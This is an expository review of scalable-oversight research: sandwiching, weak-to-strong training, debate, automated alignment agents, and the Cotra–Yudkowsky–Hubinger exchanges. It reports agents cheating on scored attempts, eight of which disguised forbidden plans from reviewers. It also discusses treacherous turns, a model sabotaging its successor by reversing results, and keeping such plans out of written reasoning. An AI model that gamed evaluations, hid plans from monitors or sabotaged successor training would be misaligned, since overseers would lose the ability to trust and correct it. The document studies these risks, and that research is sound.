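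The agents were faster than the original authors, taking days instead of months, though the authors had also run much larger experiments. The authors were better at deciding what evidence would settle the question and when to abandon an approach. Nobody compared the two on the same work, so the study doesn't establish that the agents were better engineers.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the work, and they might have preferred their own approach. Some of the organisers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. A second test on the question about tables, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, produced most of the same problems, although that agent did find a dataset with real shifts.

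The graders had also spent months on the same questions, an advantage that most overseers will lack. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers are losing the ability to take ownership of work done by models. Someone who has delegated a project from the start may not notice that the dataset is too small, even if an expert who had done the work would.

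### Twenty-eight researchers and 150 attempts

The same model did much better when it could measure its progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten known faults of language models, such as deception and flattering agreement with the user. The agents proposed training methods and tried them on small models, with about half an hour of training per attempt. After each attempt, they saw how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed on several public tests. A method scored zero if it made no improvement on one of the tests, and was disqualified if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

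Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. They each had up to eight hours per idea, and Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long would cost about $130 in model use, not counting the graphics processors, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

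The researchers say the comparison between agents and people is not direct, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' final score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly due to luck. A team of agents that spread 150 attempts evenly over the full 48 hours would have tried about 20 methods even by 6.4 hours, while people had supplied about four ideas per fault. On three of the seven faults, every human idea either scored zero or failed the check on general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. A fairer test would give both sides the same number of attempts, or compare the human ideas with the agents' first proposals.

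Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that the agents didn't need a person to point them towards a method, though all of them began by reading a survey of mostly human-written research.

The agents were better than people at trying many methods and improving the promising ones. People made this possible by choosing which faults mattered, selecting tests for them and setting the rules. They kept one test for each fault hidden from the agents. The agents' top method improved on the untrained model in all ten hidden tests, which is better evidence of real progress than the scores the agents were trying to raise.

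Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, so the rules needed enforcing. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 searched the records, which people did not read in full, so the count covers only the cheating that this model could recognise.

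Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research offers no such tests. People judge some of its tasks poorly, so automated research on them could look convincing yet contain serious errors that nobody detects. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had made the next system safe. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and note that agents have nothing to improve against when a fault is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test for it.

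In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had a slightly weaker model correct a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's safety training. On an automated audit of the ten faults, the best result scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples, far fewer than published training methods do. But it was working to raise the score on this audit, whereas Anthropic's training had to prepare the released model for everything users might ask. The seven-point difference therefore doesn't measure how close the two versions are on faults outside the audit.

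## From a measured gap to a claim about superhuman models

The scalability claim is that an oversight method that works in an experiment will also work on models far beyond human ability. How well an experiment supports this claim depends on what put the overseer at a disadvantage and on what the overseer could still do.

| Experiments | Gap | Comparison group | Ground truth | What the overseer kept | Anything superhuman? |
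|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching | specialised facts, reading time | non-experts | existing answer keys | arithmetic, reasoning, close reading | only next to people short of facts or time |
| Weak-to-strong | pretraining compute | a smaller model | answer keys, or people's choices between replies | earlier training on correct answers | no |
| Debate | mostly a hidden text | judges without the text | answer keys | the ability to understand a verified quotation | no |
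| Hurried review | time and volume | students, teachers, programmers | full readings and larger sets of tests; none at the software company | the whole text or program, and often more skill | only in speed |
| Oversight games and persuasion | strategic ability | other models, human persuaders | the result of each game; none for persuasion | favourable rules in some games | persuasion in text chats |
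| Go and chess | skill at one game | everyone | the rules | the rules, and a few positions the program misjudges | yes, in average strength |
| Profiles of current models | differs by task | a population or one reviewer | test keys | whatever the reviewer does better | on some tasks |
| Work beyond its overseers | guessing authorship, finding proofs, trial and error | freelancers, mathematicians, safety researchers | bloggers' statements, a proof checker, hidden tests | choosing the problems and the tests | yes, for parts of the work |

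Researchers could usually show that a system was superhuman only when the ground truth did not depend on anyone's judgement. The result of a Go game or a proof check, for example, is the same however little the overseer understands. Persuasion is different because researchers measured opinions, and there was no right answer for participants to find. In most of the other experiments, people could have found the right answers with more time or the missing document.

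### Three ways to extrapolate

A result could extend to a wider gap of the same kind, to a gap of a different kind, or to a gap in every dimension at once. The evidence is best for a wider gap of the same kind, because experimenters can vary the width and look for a trend. Burns and colleagues varied the gap in compute and found that larger students recovered more of the performance gap on language tasks but less on chess puzzles. Engels and colleagues fitted trends to their games, and these trends also differed between games. In Go, the ring attack won less often as KataGo searched more, but it still won most games at ten million visits. Results like these support a cautious estimate for a somewhat wider gap on the same task. The 2022 sandwiching experiment and the three-minute reading test each used a single setting per task, so they show no trend.

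Kenton and colleagues' debate experiments give the most direct evidence on whether a method that helps with one kind of gap also helps with another, and it is mostly discouraging. Debate helped three of their four judges when the experimenters hid a text from them. When nothing was hidden, it clearly helped only one of the two judges that were weaker than the debaters but could probably follow them. Debate therefore made up for missing skill much less than for missing information. Consistency checks have carried over better, from a chess engine to forecasts and bail decisions, but they only show that at least one answer is wrong.

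No experiment has tested people supervising a model that surpasses them in every dimension, because no such model exists. The nearest stand-in is a GPT-2-level model supervising GPT-4, which exceeds it in skill, breadth and knowledge. But researchers had already trained the small model on correct answers to the task, and GPT-4 was not trying to mislead it. Burns and colleagues describe this setup as removing one of the main differences between earlier experiments and the real problem. They add that future models may generalise from examples differently from today's.

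Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the view that alignment is still "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman. In late 2026, models still aren't superhuman across a broad range of tasks, but they now are at some.

### Advantages the overseer still has

Jagged abilities make realistic tests possible, such as the one with blog posts. But the overseer of a jagged model is usually still better than the model at something, and a method can succeed by relying on that advantage.

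The exam questions in the 2022 sandwiching experiment show how much such an advantage could explain. Participants working alone scored 57.2% on questions with four options. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, they knew about 43% of them, because 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 ≈ 0.57. Suppose they had answered those questions themselves and copied the model's answers to the others. The model was right 57.2% of the time when asked directly, so they would have scored

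0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

With the model's help, participants actually scored 75.4%. The calculation is rough because it assumes the model did equally well on questions people knew and on those they didn't. It also doesn't show that participants worked this way. But they could have reached their score without noticing any of the model's mistakes on questions they couldn't already answer.

People had a different advantage on the story questions, where they read more carefully than the model. A researcher who later looked through some of the transcripts described one in which the participant asked for the passage supporting the model's answer. The passage they received was relevant but supported a different answer.

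In an online discussion of the experiment, one reader argued that it had worked because people and models had complementary skills, and that the benefit would disappear once models were better at everything. Another replied that the skills would remain complementary, and that the aim was to make people better supervisors, whether or not they improved the model's score. The first reader agreed that drawing out knowledge people lacked themselves was a real success. However, the model may have had that knowledge in an accessible form because its training data included experts answering similar questions correctly, whereas no training data include a superhuman writer doing so.

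Overseers have some advantages that don't depend on being better at the task. Developers can erase a model's memory between questions, run several copies separately, and give the overseeing models more computing time than the supervised one. People also keep the right to decide what they want. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that a reviewer who cannot judge every change to a program can still judge the design decisions and requirements that each change has to satisfy, because these are short, stable and far fewer than the changes. It adds that decisions should stay with the people who are accountable for a project's costs and risks, even if an agent is better at foreseeing the results.

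The paper labels both points as opinion. People can keep authority over a system however large the capability gap, but using it well is harder. An engineer who relies on a more capable system to explain the options may approve a requirement she would have rejected if she had understood it. Somebody also has to make sure the automated check of the program against the requirement tests the right thing, and a theorem with a missing condition presents the same difficulty.

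Researchers can also give the overseer new advantages. Transluce, a research organisation, trained a model with eight billion parameters to describe what activates individual neurons in a neural network. The model's descriptions predicted the neurons' activity better than descriptions from GPT-4, a general-purpose model that is probably much larger. A specialised overseer can therefore outperform a more capable general model at one part of oversight, at least where a program can score the results.

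### Removing the advantages one at a time

Researchers could find out which advantage a method depends on by taking advantages away. In a sandwiching experiment, they could first test each participant alone and drop the questions that person answered correctly, so that the participant could contribute few facts of their own. In further versions, they could remove the participant's ability to search the story, restart the conversation, or see the correct answer after each question. They would have to recalculate the model's own score for each set of questions, since the remaining ones would be harder. If the team's lead over the model disappeared in one version, the method had depended on what that version removed.

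Khan and colleagues did something similar in their debate experiments by showing judges arguments without quotations. Accuracy was lowest in that version, which is good evidence that the judges relied on the quotations.

Removing one advantage at a time can miss the effect of two advantages that substitute for each other. Suppose overseers are right 80% of the time when they can search the text and repeat their questions. Removing either ability alone lowers accuracy to 78%, but removing both lowers it to 60%. A researcher who removed only one at a time would conclude that neither mattered much. Testing every combination of four advantages takes 16 versions of the experiment, which is expensive with people but feasible with models as overseers.

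An older model might also serve as the overseer. One participant in the online discussion suggested Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024. It can follow instructions and hold a conversation, but is probably worse than the newest Claude models at nearly every task. Pairing it with one of them would come closer to an all-round gap than most experiments with people do. The result would still be about a model overseer, whose mistakes may resemble the newer model's more than a person's would.

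### Yudkowsky and Hubinger's objections

In 2021, Cotra asked what would happen once models passed the best human experts. She assumed that techniques which had helped less capable people match more capable ones would have a good chance of still working. If they had worked in several fields and for people at several levels, without using the experts' knowledge, she saw no particular reason for them to stop working when a model went from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better.

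Yudkowsky, who commented on a draft of her proposal, thought this idea needed very careful hedging. He asked whether the technique had worked only on an AI too weak to model human psychology in detail, whether the experimenters had applied only a little optimisation (pressure towards a high score), and whether they had tested the system under its training conditions. A far more capable system could understand its overseers, search much harder for whatever they approve of, and change the conditions by its own actions.

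These questions concern a gap that is both wider and different in kind. Cotra's assumption is about a small step past the best humans, so it could be correct even if Yudkowsky is right about a large one. Current models already persuade strangers in text conversations better than expert human persuaders do, so researchers can now study part of what worried him using a model that is good at influencing people.

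Yudkowsky would have preferred a system that was superhuman at engineering but worse than humans at understanding and manipulating people, if such a system is possible. Cotra agreed that this could be very valuable and added it to her proposal. Such a system would be jagged by design and would leave its overseers with an advantage against deception. The persuasion results suggest that current models are not developing this way.

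He did see a use for sandwiching. Researchers could try to build a system that doesn't fool people who are easy to fool, while the system is still too weak to fool people who are harder to fool. The second group could then check whether the method had worked. He added that the check would be valid only if the researchers didn't try too many times or use too capable a system.

A more basic objection is that success with a weaker model might provide little evidence about a treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well during training because it is being watched, then acts against its overseers once it can get away with it. Cotra conceded that her projects did not address this directly. She expected milder forms of treachery to appear first, when models were too weak to do catastrophic harm, and thought people who had experience aligning real models would be better able to study them. She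 also thought a significant share of the risk came from more ordinary failures.

Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, who was also at MIRI, put more hope in finding out what a model is thinking. Yudkowsky thought this could provide warnings before a model became able to hide its thoughts, though he feared that developers in a race would ignore the warnings. Hubinger thought that if a model was already trying to trick the tools used to inspect it, the developers had lost. He wanted to use the tools earlier, to find training methods that avoid producing such a model.

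Shah suggested that an overseer who can see how a model reasons could reward right answers reached for the right reasons, which would hopefully select against treachery. Cotra was wary of this because training a model to look good to an inspection tool can also teach it to fool the tool. Hubinger considered the risk manageable. He argued that ordinary training is not clever, so a good overseer can mostly avoid being tricked by it, whereas a deceptive model would be much harder to resist.

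A later experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues gives some reason for caution. Training made a model's wrong answers more convincing to readers, without any evidence that the model intended to deceive them. But the readers were short of time, so the result doesn't show that a well-equipped overseer would be fooled.

Hubinger also doubted that medical advice was a good task to practise on. He expected researchers to spend most of their effort on engineering specific to medicine, and preferred to work directly on getting GPT-3 to answer honestly. Cotra replied that a project about honesty might mostly correct errors that people can already notice, and that the interesting challenge was getting a model to add something its overseers lacked. Hubinger found this more convincing than he had expected, but still worried about useless product engineering. Both liked OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit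 posts as an example of what they wanted.

### One model oversees the next

A common plan for aligning models far beyond human ability is to have each aligned model help align a slightly more capable one. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* criticizes an essay that concludes this process can apparently continue to very high levels of capability. The critic believes that only another superhuman system can oversee a superhuman one. The critic had predicted that systems below human level could oversee each other, and so sees their success as little evidence about superhuman systems.

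An experiment could settle the disagreement only if it covered an increase in model capability for which the two sides expect different results, such as the increase from just below the best human experts to just above them.

A reader of a later essay by Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, compared the plan to mathematical induction. The reader argued that the first case holds because Claude 3 Opus was well aligned, and that at each later step an aligned model can help align its successor, which is less capable than the overseer for most of its training and so can acquire good values early. The reader cited the 2022 sandwiching experiment as evidence that such steps work.

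Induction needs a step that works from every starting point. The participants in that experiment overcame a lack of facts and reading time, but that doesn't show that the next overseer could overcome deliberate deception or a lack of skill. The plan therefore tacitly assumes that every step involves the same kind of gap.

Engels and colleagues' calculations build in this premise, because a single straight line describes overseers at every step and another describes their opponents. Even then, the steps need not be equally hard. Let *s* be the size of each step in general ability, and let α<sub>G</sub> and α<sub>H</sub> be the slopes for overseers and opponents. From one step to the next, the overseer's lead in the game changes by

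(α<sub>G</sub> − α<sub>H</sub>) × s

Suppose each step is 100 points, the slopes are 0.5 and 1, and the first overseer is 200 points ahead. The lead shrinks by 50 points per step, so the chance of success falls from 76% at the first step to 50% at the fifth. The chance of succeeding at all five is about 10%, compared with 25% if every step were as easy as the first. A later step could be harder still if the kind of gap changes, and the results of earlier steps would not show this in advance.

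Hubinger agreed that the plan was the main hope and had a reasonable chance of working. But he argued that capabilities grow exponentially, so the gap between each model and its successor keeps widening. Another participant asked what unit he was using. Growth is exponential when measured by METR's time horizon, but Chatbot Arena ratings and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen roughly linearly. A further comment cited computer chess, where hardware improved 100- to 1,000-fold per decade while ratings rose by only about 400 points.

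None of these scales measures how hard the next model is to oversee. To measure this, researchers could plant mistakes in each new model's work and record what share of them its predecessor finds. If the share stayed level over several generations, that would lend the premise some support. A falling share would support Hubinger's worry, even if benchmark scores rose in a straight line.

Hubinger was more concerned about sabotage. A misaligned model that helps design its successor could align that successor to itself instead of to people, and leave any attempt to take power to later models. This might require only simple changes, such as reversing the sign of some experimental results. Every later step could then meet the overseer's standards and still pass on the misalignment. The reader who had proposed the induction replied that developers would have plenty of time to use a suspicious model's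 predecessor to examine it, and would probably see signs of sabotage in the suspicious model's written reasoning. Hubinger doubted that a model would need to write down such simple sabotage. Another participant thought that having to keep a plan out of its written reasoning would severely limit what a model could do.

Developers do not yet appear to rely on such a chain. Hubinger said that Anthropic still extensively used direct human review to catch alignment problems. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this sort in production.

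### Combining stronger overseers with better generalisation

Scalable oversight is meant to make the overseer stronger, while weak-to-strong methods are meant to get the student to learn the right lesson from a weak overseer. In a forum post written with help from Shlegeris and others, Ansh argues that researchers should treat the two as one line of research, mixing the methods freely and comparing each new method with alternatives of both kinds.

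In one of the post's examples, a rater can ask the model to criticise two replies, then chooses one and states how confident they are. Researchers train a reward model only on the confident choices, or on all of them with a method that encourages confident predictions. The criticism helps the rater, and the training reduces the effect of the errors that remain. But the training would not remove errors the rater is sure about. In the 2022 experiment, about a fifth of the exam answers that had the group's highest confidence were wrong.

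In another example, a person divides a task into parts and gives them to copies of a weak model. A stronger model then learns from the combined answers. The researchers add random errors to these answers, hoping the stronger model will learn the task instead of simulating the person and the weak models. Burns and colleagues' results offer some support for this, since random errors largely cancelled out. But adding random errors does not remove a mistake that the person and the weak models make every time.

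Ansh would test every method under two assumptions. If the model is not trying to undermine its overseers, a sandwiching experiment with hidden answers is enough. If it is, a separate team should produce versions of the model that try to defeat the method, and the method's developers should show that it still works. Ansh considers this second test too harsh on some weak-to-strong methods, especially those that examine a model's internals, because the opposing team may change the internals more than a real schemer could. One commenter expected no weak-to-strong method to pass, but thought some scalable oversight methods would. A student that behaves well wherever its supervisor can judge, and badly elsewhere, would agree with every reliable label.

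The post also suggests an alternative to extrapolating from easy tasks to hard ones, which is to train a model on hard tasks whose results people can judge and hope that its good behaviour carries over to a subject of similar difficulty that they can't judge as well. For example, designing secure cryptography may be as hard as AI safety research, and people may judge it better only because they have worked on it for longer. Ansh expects transfer between subjects to be easier than a jump in difficulty, at least at first, but admits to knowing little about cryptography. A scheming model could recognise which subject people can check and behave well only in that subject.

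Researchers have too little evidence to say which approach is best for AI agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares debate with recursive reward modelling, in which a hierarchy of models helps people judge, and with process reward models, which score each step of the work separately. The survey favours scoring individual steps in mathematics, where each step can have a checkable answer, but considers it premature to rank the methods for agents, whose work often has no such answers.

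### When a failure at a small gap is informative

An oversight method can also fail because the overseer is too weak to use it. Ansh gives this as a practical reason why researchers had studied the two approaches separately. A judge in a debate has to follow instructions, whereas a GPT-2-level supervisor only has to produce labels. When the post appeared, the models that could follow instructions well enough were not far behind the best ones, so experimenters could have a competent overseer or a wide gap, but not both. They can now have both, because GPT-4 can follow instructions and Claude Mythos has a time horizon more than 200 times as long as GPT-4's.

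Engels and colleagues call the lowest part of their curve "task incompetence". Their example is a toddler, who loses every game of chess. Nobody could learn from those games whether a coach's advice was good. Oversight experiments have the same problem if the overseer cannot do the job at all.

To check whether an overseer can do its job at all, experimenters can give it an easier version, such as judging a debate between models weaker than itself or judging with the decisive evidence in front of it. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, got no benefit from debates about a hidden text but did better when it could see the text. It could answer some questions about what it read but perhaps couldn't follow a debate, so its failure is weak evidence against debate. The study's logic debates are more informative because Gemini 1.5 Pro misjudged arguments between copies of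 itself.

A method that fails with a competent overseer at a small gap may still work at a larger one. Burns and colleagues' confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, but much better for the largest. It relies on the student's own knowledge, which improves as the student becomes more capable. Debate and critique also require the overseer to follow what the models produce, which becomes harder as the gap widens. If a competent overseer cannot use them across a small gap, there is little reason to expect success across a larger one.
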